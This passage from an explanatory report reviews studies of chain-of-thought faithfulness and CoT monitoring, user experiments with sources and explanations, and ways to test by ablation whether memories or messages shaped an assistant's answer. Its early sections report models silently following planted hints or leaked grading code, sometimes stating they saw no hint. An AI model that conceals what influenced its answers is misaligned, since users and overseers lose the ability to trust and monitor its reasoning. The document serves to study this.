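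OpenAI's models seem to have become worse at mentioning the hints they follow. GPT-5 was fairly faithful in the Redwood study, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. The study had access only to summaries of these models' reasoning, which may partly explain the result. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* compared models from several companies and found that GPT-5.5 was the most likely to leave out the hints it followed, although it was only moderately likely to follow them.

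### When the information comes from a memory or a file

Hints can appear in the user's message, but assistants also often use tools to retrieve memories, emails and files that may contain them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether it matters where a hint appears. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the context contained information about the user's politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either stated the user's preference directly or left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

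Gema and colleagues counted how often the answer followed the user's preference, and how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. They combined the two into one measure:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those, the rate of silent adoption across all answers is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30.

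All 15 open models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. If an assistant works out from old emails that a user is vegetarian, it is therefore less likely to cite the diet in its reasoning than if the user had mentioned it. The experiment didn't test memories that software places in the hidden instructions, so the gap may be different for those.

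Telling the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. For seven models, the instruction narrowed the gap between how often they silently adopted information from tool results and from user messages, but for four it widened the gap. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently adopted information from the user's message more often.

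The researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to judge from each conversation whether the model had tailored its answer. With the reasoning included, Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Without the reasoning, its score fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and did not clearly change when the preference came from a tool. The reasoning may add very little for someone who can already see the whole context and the answer.

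### Whether planted hints are too artificial

Few people paste leaked answer keys into a chat, so a model's response to one may not reveal much about ordinary use. But reasoning can be unfaithful even when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents cases such as contradictory answers to paired yes-or-no questions and illogical shortcuts in difficult maths problems. When asked in a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed shortcuts. It also reported illogical steps in 40 other answers where people had not confirmed one, so its recognition of the 13 is only modest evidence that it knew what it had done.

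Tests with artificial hints may even overstate how openly models name what influenced them. Most of these hints point to a wrong answer, which gives the model a reason to mention them, while details such as a user's diet or budget are usually helpful. In the Redwood study, all 30 models were less faithful when they followed a correct hint than an incorrect one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of the correct answers may not have come from the hint, because models sometimes get a question right on a second try. When the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer unaided, the median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap.

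Duzan and Stickland (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that casual asides changed models' choices, such as which flight to book, but that the models' reasoning seldom showed this influence.

### Omissions and false statements

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be accurate in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the planted-hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affected an answer.

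They tested whether a hint can work through reasoning that never mentions it. They took the reasoning a model wrote without the hint (the original reasoning) and the reasoning it wrote with the hint (the new reasoning), then mixed the two with hinted and unhinted questions. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

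indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The hint had changed the reasoning in ways that made the hinted answer more likely, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. Similarly, a vegetarian memory might lead a model to consider only chickpeas, lentils and tofu without saying why. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out the hint because they write reasoning to reach an answer, and naming the hint may not help with that.

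Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question, though a user normally sees only one. For the small model Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped with metadata or black squares. The Gemma figure may be too high, because only 36% of the mentions reported by the automatic judge were real, and false alarms become more likely over 16 tries.

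Some reasoning is misleading, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models stated that they saw no hints while following one. The Redwood study includes a subtler example, in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked about a mentally competent 87-year-old who refuses insulin, and leaked grading code pointed to seeking a legal guardian. The model's reasoning mentioned the code several times, said it shouldn't rely on it, and concluded that the hospital should respect the refusal. The final answer was to seek a guardian. It gave arguments about safeguards and liability but didn't mention the code, so a user who read only the answer couldn't have told that the code was involved. Claude Opus 4.8 judged this faithful because the reasoning mentioned the code and the answer then changed to match it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed because the reasoning had argued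 against using the code.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can follow a clue such as "the answer is (A)" without working anything out. If a clue takes several steps to understand, the model has to visibly write out some of those steps. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. The questions were maths problems whose answers the models couldn't work out unaided or easily guess. One clue hid the answer in a calculation inside a software update message.

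METR counted reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three possible failures in 21,272 runs. Models were unreliable under a stricter standard that required the reasoning to mention the clue, even when the clues were complex. METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently, so the result may not carry over to ordinary requests.

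*LLM CoTs remain monitorable* found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but when a hint required calculation, they followed it hardly more often than chance would explain. Duzan and Stickland's results are less encouraging. When a model had to combine several scattered facts to understand an aside, an automatic monitor detected the influence in only 51% of changed choices, up from 12% for simple asides.

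When a model plans a dinner, for example, its visible reasoning is more likely to mention a budget it had to calculate from three earlier messages than a diet it could apply directly. Most preferences, allergies and style requests can also be applied directly, so they are among the influences most easily left out of the reasoning.

### What a user can infer

The answer usually mentions less than the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted answer. In 55.4% of them only the reasoning contained such words, in 32.4% both did, and in 11.8% neither did. These figures probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the reasoning was much longer and common words such as "source" or "pattern" counted as mentions. The prompt also asked the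 model to select one option, which gave it little reason to discuss the hint in its answer. Still, the reasoning panel is worth opening for a user who wants to know whether an earlier message mattered.

Reasoning that connects a detail from the message to a decision is better evidence of influence than reasoning that only mentions the detail. For example, "The user can't eat nuts, so I'll use pumpkin seeds instead of cashews" is fairly good evidence that the allergy influenced the dish, while "The user mentioned a nut allergy and a broken oven" shows only that the model had both facts available.

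If the reasoning doesn't mention the message, the user has learned less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the message influenced the answer, and that the reasoning never mentions a message that had no influence. If the reasoning would mention a real influence 70% of the time, roughly the average in Young's main study, then no mention lowers the chance of influence to

(0.50 × 0.30) / (0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50) = 23%

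At the 35.5% rate for hints about the model's own earlier answer, the chance falls only to 39%. A summary that drops some of the mentions would leave the chance higher. If the assistant wrote no reasoning before the answer, the chance stays at 50%. In the 2026 data, ChatGPT's default model almost never wrote reasoning before answering.

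## What people do when shown sources and explanations

Sources and explanations help only users who read them and draw the right conclusions. Researchers have mostly tested this with factual questions, because they can count how often people accept a wrong answer. In most of these experiments, the sources had no part in producing the answer. The results therefore show how people use evidence that might support an answer, which may differ from how they would use information about what influenced it.

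### Catching wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Everyone saw some responses that gave only the answer, some that added a paragraph of explanation, some that added links to three web pages, and some that added both.

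| What Theta's response contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall if Theta is right 50% of the time | Correct overall if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

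The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that people would react the same way to a more accurate assistant. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. But people given only an answer and sources still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. They were also more confident in their final answers to those questions than people who saw no sources (5.43 versus 4.92 on a 7-point scale).

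In the tasks that included sources, people clicked on a source link about 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't open one. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may account for only part of this difference.

People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose by chance, and the two groups of explanations covered different questions, so the questions themselves could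 explain some of the gap.

Kim and colleagues paired explanations from ChatGPT with links from Perplexity, so the linked pages can't have influenced the explanations beside them. The links helped as support for the explanations, because they were real and mostly accurate.

An explanation from a second AI can make errors harder to catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group of 54 could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

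| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 5.4 |

The estimates in the fifth column follow from the two columns before it and the 30% error rate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they dealt with errors very differently. People with the AI explanation accepted nearly all the right answers, but also more than half the wrong ones. Their accuracy on wrong answers was 1.18 standard deviations below that of the full-article group, a large effect. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements.

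The paragraphs had a smaller drawback. People who saw them rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% in the full-article group, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a longer answer. All three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as a location. On lists and summaries, the full-article group did better than the group with AI explanations.

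The explanations in this experiment were one-sided because Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct. A more balanced explanation might do less harm. But an assistant asked "Why did you say that?" about its own dinner suggestion is also likely to defend it, so users may face the same problem.

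### Trust without checking

Citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. After ChatGPT wrote an answer, the software searched Google for matching pages to cite. Some participants instead saw random links from other people's questions.

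Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. With random citations, the gain was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13. This is weak evidence for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations increase trust, because each of the two estimates behind the 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

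Participants had to hover over a citation to see where it led. They did this for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers with citations. They tended to give lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Seeing the link may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment did not measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

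A much larger experiment found that source labels make little difference when people can't open the sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. In half the designs the answer was wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Each screenshot showed source icons alone, a confidence label or percentage, source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed, or none of these.

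The type of display accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in people's ratings. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived accuracy between any two displays, including the one with no sources or confidence information. Some displays produced more trust than others, but those differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

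The confidence level shown with an answer affected people more than the design of the display did. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so a misleading label affected people about as much as an error in the answer did.

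These results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources help. Their participants could open the links and compare them with the answer, while Warren and colleagues' participants could only see that sources existed.

### Citations to the steps behind a number

Some citations show how an assistant produced a claim. For *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses records of website visits. It saves each step of its analysis in a table and links each number in its answer to the steps that produced it. Users can hover over a number to read those steps in plain language.

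In one example, Gemini reported that 31.30% of South African mobile users abandoned their purchase between filling a cart and starting to pay. This is a share of all visitors, since the steps show that 67.3% of them added an item and 36% reached the checkout. A reader might take it as a share of the people who had put something in a cart, but about 47% of those people gave up.

Law and colleagues ran two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants judged claims with these citations, with the computer code behind the claims, or with no explanation. In the first experiment, all the claims were right, and people with citations rated them as more accurate than people with no explanation did. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people with citations rated the wrong ones as less accurate than either other group did.

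A display that only raised trust would have made the wrong claims seem more accurate too. But the two experiments involved different tasks, since the chatbot produced its own findings in one and checked claims it was given in the other. The method also depends on the chatbot calculating its answer in separate steps that software can record. No such record exists for how a model weighs a user's saved diet against a request for something quick.

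### Heatmaps of the prompt

Developers are the main audience for heatmap tools, and the tests with people have been small or have measured only opinions.

PromptExp, Dong and colleagues' tool, can shade words, sentences or larger components of a prompt, such as the instructions or a set of examples. Users can then edit the prompt and run it again. In a user study, participants judged the explanations reasonable and accurate in more than 80% of cases. They also found the explanations useful for understanding why a model had misclassified a text and for shortening prompts. Since participants couldn't see what the model had relied on, their ratings mainly measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

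*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that lets the user select a word, sentence or paragraph of an answer. The tool then shades all the text before the selection, including earlier parts of the same answer, using scores computed from gradients. The developers illustrate it with their own case studies and do not report a test with participants.

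One of these case studies resembles the nut allergy problem. A developer's feature for recommending dishes suggests quiche to a user who can't eat eggs. The developer selects the recommendation, and the heatmap highlights a worked example in the prompt that recommends onion soup to a diner who dislikes onions. The developer corrects the example and reruns the prompt to test the fix.

Another case study shows how a heatmap can improve without the answer improving. A model gets a sum wrong, and the heatmap's shading is spread evenly across the earlier calculations. When the developer removes some distracting notation from the prompt, the shading concentrates on the numbers that matter, but the model still gets the sum wrong.

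Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested a heatmap with users. One page of ELIA, a web application, shows the heatmap, which scores the link between each prompt token and each output token, along with an explanation written by a second model. Two other pages show what kind of task the first model seems to be doing and how information moves through its layers. Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried all three pages, rated them, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

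The heatmap received the lowest rating in the study, a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use. Yet the students answered nearly all the questions correctly, and even those new to language models averaged 95%. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the written explanations helped beginners do as well as experts. The study can't confirm this, because every student saw the explanations and the questions may simply have been easy. With only 18 people, it could also have missed a real difference between the two groups.

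An older tool, *PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023), is designed to help people without technical training improve their prompts. It suggests new keywords, rewordings and examples, then shows how each version performs on 20 test cases. Users can therefore see whether a change of wording changed the results, but the tool is meant to find better prompts, not to explain a particular answer. Three experts in language processing helped set its design goals. In a comparison with a simpler tool, non-experts rated PromptAid's features as highly useful for a task that involved sorting texts by topic.

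### What people believe assistants remember

Research on AI memory relies more on interviews and surveys, and it has focused on what assistants store. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, surveyed 146 Americans who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it, and who described 179 such incidents. Because the researchers recruited only people with this experience, the survey can't show how common it is.

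Many participants didn't know whether the assistant would keep what they said after the conversation. Some found out only later that it had, and others hadn't thought about storage when they shared the information. After deleting the information, one person still wondered whether it was "truly gone", and others wanted explicit confirmation. Some did nothing because they couldn't find the right setting or didn't expect it to work.

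The information people wanted the assistant to forget fell into 15 categories. Some were familiar, such as health and finances, but others were less obvious, such as negative remarks about oneself or conflicts with friends. People often shared such details because they needed advice. They wanted the assistant to use the information in that conversation and then not keep it.

Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a system that works this way. Users choose which categories to protect, and all 15 are selected at first. When a message falls into a protected category, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. Users can loosen the protection for any conversation.

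Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page, using a made-up scenario based on one of their own experiences. They found FENCE more usable and trustworthy, and said they better understood what it would remember and why. But the study measured understanding with a questionnaire about how predictable the system seemed, and people can feel that they understand a system while being wrong about what it will do.

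The default settings can also keep useful information out of memory. A nut allergy is health information, so FENCE would not remember a conversation that mentioned it. The user would then have to mention the allergy again in the next chat or risk getting a recipe with cashews.

The survey contains little evidence about whether people notice memory affecting an answer. Xu and colleagues cite studies which found that users often only partly understand how assistants recall memories and how those memories affect replies. Another study they cite found that giving a chatbot a memory lowered people's opinion of it when they couldn't see what it remembered, but raised it when they could. As with citations, showing people what an assistant remembers can improve their opinion of it without helping them work out what shaped a particular reply.

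People may notice an AI assistant's memory most when it fails. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used an emotional support companion for two weeks, over 1,093 sessions. Its support felt personal partly because it remembered their experiences, but its limits showed when it repeated advice and forgot corrections. Participants' sense of being understood came more from the companion asking about their situation and acknowledging their feelings, and had little to do with how accurately it estimated their emotions.

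### Why people ask for things that may not help them

In interviews and surveys, people say that sources and explanations matter to them. Before running their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, who saw sources as useful or even crucial. They also surveyed 1,000 American adults, 95% of whom said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time. Reviewing the assistant's sources was among the most common ways to check.

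The survey seems to conflict with the experiments, in which people ignored most sources, partly because the studies counted different things. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people checked the citations on only 9.8% of answers, but 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say they sometimes check. Only 14 of the 1,000 people in the survey said they always check.

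How often people open sources also depends on the setting. Before their main experiment, which was online, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These people opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Having a researcher present may have made them more careful. People paid to answer trivia questions online also have little reason to check sources, and might check more often if the question were about their own health. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush.

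People like explanations that lead them to accept errors. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation raised people's rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given AI explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people given the full article, yet they found the explanations more useful than the other group found the article. People may stop looking for problems once an explanation has answered their immediate question.

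Interviews can still point to designs that work. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see the exact passage behind each claim, because opening and searching a whole page took too much effort. Irons and colleagues found that showing passages saved time without making people worse at catching errors. The interviews also revealed confusion about what "85% confident" meant, which an experiment that only measured trust would have missed. Some interviewees thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that came from the source.

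People may also misunderstand what a source or explanation represents. In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations or citations as at least a rough account of how it had reached its answer. One participant considered a citation an explanation in itself, because it implied that the information came from that source. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it got its answers. Users who assume that sources show how an answer was reached could read the memories listed under a dinner plan as the reasons for choosing the dish.

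### A user's own earlier messages

None of these studies tested whether it helps people to see which of their own earlier messages influenced an answer. The experiments with sources used single questions, the heatmap tools explained prompts, and the memory studies dealt mainly with what assistants keep.

Their results may not carry over, partly because a personal detail is much easier to check than a web page. If "vegetarian" appears under a dinner plan, the user knows at once whether it is still true. They don't need to open anything, which removes the main reason people gave for not checking sources. But they can't use an outside source to check whether the detail affected the plan.

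The measure of success would also have to change. The experiments above measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, but a dinner plan has no single right answer. An experiment on attribution could instead test whether people can identify the message that changed the plan, or predict what the assistant would suggest without it. Researchers would first need to determine both through ablation.

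## Tests a user can run and what a built-in tool would need

A user can run a simple ablation on their own chat. To check whether their diet shaped a dinner plan, they can change or remove the message that mentions it, get several new answers, and compare them with several answers to the original chat.

The user should first choose a feature that each answer either has or lacks, such as whether the dish is meatless. No two answers are identical, so someone who looks for differences afterwards will always find one.

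### How many answers to compare

Suppose the assistant suggests a meatless dish in 5 of 5 answers with the message and in 1 of 5 without it. Six of the ten answers are meatless. If the message made no difference, chance alone decided how those six fell between the two groups. There are 252 ways to divide ten answers into two groups of five:

| Meatless answers with the message | Meatless answers without it | Number of ways |
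|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 120 |
| 2 | 4 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |

*Fisher's exact test* adds up the splits that are no more likely than the observed one. For 5 against 1, the result, called a p-value, is

p = (6 + 6) / 252 = 0.048

For 4 against 2, it is

p = (60 + 6 + 60 + 6) / 252 = 0.52

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they take a difference seriously. The first result just meets this standard, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the second more than half the time.

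In the second case, ten answers are too few to tell whether the message had an effect. The observed difference is 40 percentage points, but a standard 95% confidence interval (Newcombe's method) runs from a 16-point decrease to a 73-point increase.

One new answer from each version is even weaker evidence. If the assistant suggests a meatless dish 60% of the time regardless of what the user has said, one answer will include meat and the other won't in 48% of comparisons (2 × 0.60 × 0.40). Fisher's test always gives a p-value of 1 when there is only one answer from each version.

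Comparing five answers from each version can miss even a very large effect. In the earlier example, removing both mentions of vegetarianism lowered the chance of a meatless dish from 0.90 to 0.20. With five answers from each version, the p-value would be below 0.05 only about 54% of the time. With ten from each, it would be below 0.05 about 84% of the time.

Testing many messages makes a false alarm more likely. If half of all answers are meatless regardless of the context, a five-against-five comparison has about a 2% chance of a p-value below 0.05. With separate tests of 20 irrelevant messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 35%. A surprising result is worth checking by repeating the comparison with fresh answers.

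### Editing the conversation

After changing an early message, the user has to resend their later messages and let the assistant reply to each one again. This captures influence that passed through the assistant's own replies, such as its "nut-free" list. Replaying the chat once and then retrying only the last answer five times is faster, but all five answers then depend on the same intermediate replies, so a chance difference in one of those replies could look like an effect of the edit.

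Apps differ in how easy they make this. In June 2026, ChatGPT users could edit any of their messages, retry any response, or branch into a new chat from an earlier reply, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Branching from the reply just before the message in question is safest because it leaves the original chat unchanged. By late November, the equivalent help page for GPT-6 no longer included these instructions.

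In *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, an August 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, ChatGPT users complained that they could no longer return to the original version after editing a message. One suggested looking for it in a data export. In an undated thread, *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses Once A New Message Is Sent*, a user could edit a message only until they sent the next one. These may have been bugs, but anyone running a test should copy the original answers first.

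Gemini can regenerate only the most recent response in a chat, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. A guide by Artificial Ideas reports that editing a message in Claude creates a branch and keeps the original, but editing one in Gemini overwrites it.

The model can also change partway through a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may continue with another model after a user reaches a limit. On the $200 plan, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking when the weekly allowance runs out. If the user collects all the answers with the message before any without it, a switch could produce a difference unrelated to the message. Alternating between runs with and without the message reduces this risk.

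### Switching off memory

Users can't edit a memory out of a single conversation, but they can start a conversation without any memories. The controls remove different things:

| Control | What it switches off | Personal information that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Memory, custom instructions and plugins | Safety-relevant context, in rare cases |
| Gemini chat with Personal Intelligence off | Past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps | Anything Gemini has already mentioned in that chat |
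| Claude incognito chat | Memory | Personal preferences and custom styles |

The companies don't describe any of these controls as removing their own hidden instructions.

Temporary chats in ChatGPT used to exclude memories, but Notebookcheck reported that they have been able to read memories since late August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users now choose "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized" before the first message and can't change that choice later.

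The user can ask for a dinner plan in five personalised temporary chats and five unpersonalised ones. This is a fairly clean test because neither kind creates memories unless the user saves the chat, so one run can't affect the next. In ordinary chats, the assistant might draw on the first few requests when answering later ones.

A difference between the two groups would show that personalisation affected the plan, but not whether the cause was a memory, a custom instruction or a plugin. To test only the diet, the user could open ten unpersonalised chats and add "I'm vegetarian" to the request in five of them. Comparing the plans would show whether the fact can change them. But a stored memory may have a weaker effect than the same words in the request, so a difference wouldn't prove that the memory changed the original answer.

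Claude's incognito mode isolates the effect of memory better because Claude can still use the user's preferences and styles there, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Users can also turn memory off for one chat, but that chat stays in their history, where Claude can find it when searching from other conversations. Incognito chats are therefore better for repeated tests.

In Gemini, "Try without personalization" regenerates a single reply, which is a quick way to check for the "over-personalization" Woodward warns of, in which Gemini connects unrelated topics. But one regenerated reply has all the weaknesses of a one-against-one comparison. Repeating the request in new chats, half of them with Personal Intelligence off, gives better evidence. Temporary chats are another option because they exclude personalised responses, as 9to5Google (2025) reported when Google introduced them.

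Deleting a memory and asking again straight away is a poor test. OpenAI says deletions can take time to reach every part of the system, and the same information may be in the memory summary, other chats, files or connected apps. Google says deleting an email or photo from a connected app may not affect Gemini until days later. If a meal plan is still vegetarian after the user deletes that preference, the assistant may still have the information.

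### What the tool would have to do

A tool inside the assistant could run these comparisons automatically, and it could test parts of the context that users can't see or edit.

A built-in tool would first need a record of everything the model received for the answer, in the original order: hidden instructions, memories, search results, files, any summary of earlier turns, and the conversation itself. Today's source lists can leave things out, so they can't replace this record. Scores calculated from an incomplete context can also be wrong, as the *Tokengeist* test without the system prompt showed.

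The user would then select a sentence of the answer, and the tool would score each part of the context by its influence on that sentence. Seekr, a company that sells AI software to businesses, offers developers something similar based on ContextCite. A developer submits a context, a question and a response, and can highlight part of the response. The service runs 32 to 256 ablations and returns the top five sources by default. It can score sentences or paragraphs, and the sources can include the system prompt and tool call results.

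A tool built into a chat assistant would also have to trace information to its original source. If one of the assistant's own replies scores highest, the tool should show the turn where that information entered the conversation. If a memory scores highest, the tool should show the original words so the user can check whether the assistant recorded them accurately. If the user has deleted the original chat, the tool can only indicate that the source is gone.

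A score doesn't show what the assistant would have suggested without a given item, so the tool also needs a button that reruns the request with that item removed. The button should let the user remove only the "vegetarian" memory, to see what deleting it would do, or every mention of the diet, to see whether the diet affected the answer at all.

The tool should generate several answers with the item and several without it, using the same model and settings, and display the counts. "Meatless in 9 of 10 answers with this memory and 3 of 10 without it" is easy to understand, and its p-value is about 0.02. If the counts were 4 of 5 and 2 of 5, the tool should report that the result is inconclusive, not that the memory had no effect. It could check its influence scores by recalculating them with a different random set of removals. If the ranking changes, the tool shouldn't present the top item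 as the main influence.

### What it would cost

Explaining an answer by ablation can cost far more than writing it. Take a conversation of 20,000 tokens and 32 ablated passes that each process the full length, with placeholders where text is missing:

32 × 20,000 = 640,000 tokens

In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers $8 per million input tokens and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same input price as Astra's. The passes would cost $5.12 with Astra or $1.28 with Sol. Writing a 300-token answer to the same conversation with Astra costs about $0.17, so explaining it would cost about 30 times as much. At Seekr's maximum of 256 passes, the cost with Astra would reach $40.96. These are list prices, and a company running its own model may pay much less.

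Deleting the text instead of replacing it with placeholders roughly halves the cost, because ContextCite removes about half the sentences in each pass.

Caching can reduce the cost further. When several requests begin with the same text, the company can reuse its earlier calculations for that text. Astra's price for cached input is $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price, and Fable 5.2's is $0.20, a fortieth. But the discount applies only to text before the first change, since the model's calculations for each token depend on everything before it. ContextCite's random removals usually change something near the start of the conversation, so caching hardly helps.

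It helps more when the tool removes one whole turn at a time. Suppose the conversation has 20 turns of 1,000 tokens each. Removing each turn once takes 20 passes and 380,000 tokens. Half of those tokens come before the removed turn, so the tool can take them from the cache:

190,000 tokens at $8 per million + 190,000 tokens at $0.40 per million ≈ $1.60

Storing the conversation in the cache costs another $0.20, for a total of $1.80. If turn 15 scored highest and had ten sentences of equal length, scoring each sentence would add about $0.49. However, removing one turn at a time misses information that appears in two turns.

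The rerun button is cheaper. The table assumes answers of 300 tokens with no written reasoning, which would add to the cost.

| Task for a 20,000-token conversation | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random ablations, full length | $5.12 | $1.28 |
| 32 random ablations, half the text deleted | $2.56 | $0.64 |
| Removing each of 20 turns once, with caching | $1.80 | $0.45 |
| Five answers with an item and five without, with caching | $0.58 | $0.15 |
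| Ten answers with an item and ten without, with caching | $0.78 | $0.20 |
| Attention-based scoring with AT2 | Under $0.08 | Under $0.02 |

Doubling the number of answers adds only about $0.20 with Astra, because most of the extra input comes from the cache. It raises the chance of detecting the large effect in the vegetarian example from 54% to 84%.

The AT2 figures assume that computing its scores costs less than half as much as one pass, in line with the time it took in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. AT2 also needs about 64,000 passes of training for each model, which would cost about $10,000 at 20,000 tokens per pass and Astra's list price. That is very little for a company with millions of users. A sensible design would use AT2 to pick a few candidates and then run the with-and-without comparison on the one the user chooses. A typical request would then cost well under a dollar,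 if AT2 works as well on the largest models as it did on the small ones Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested.

### Why companies might hold back

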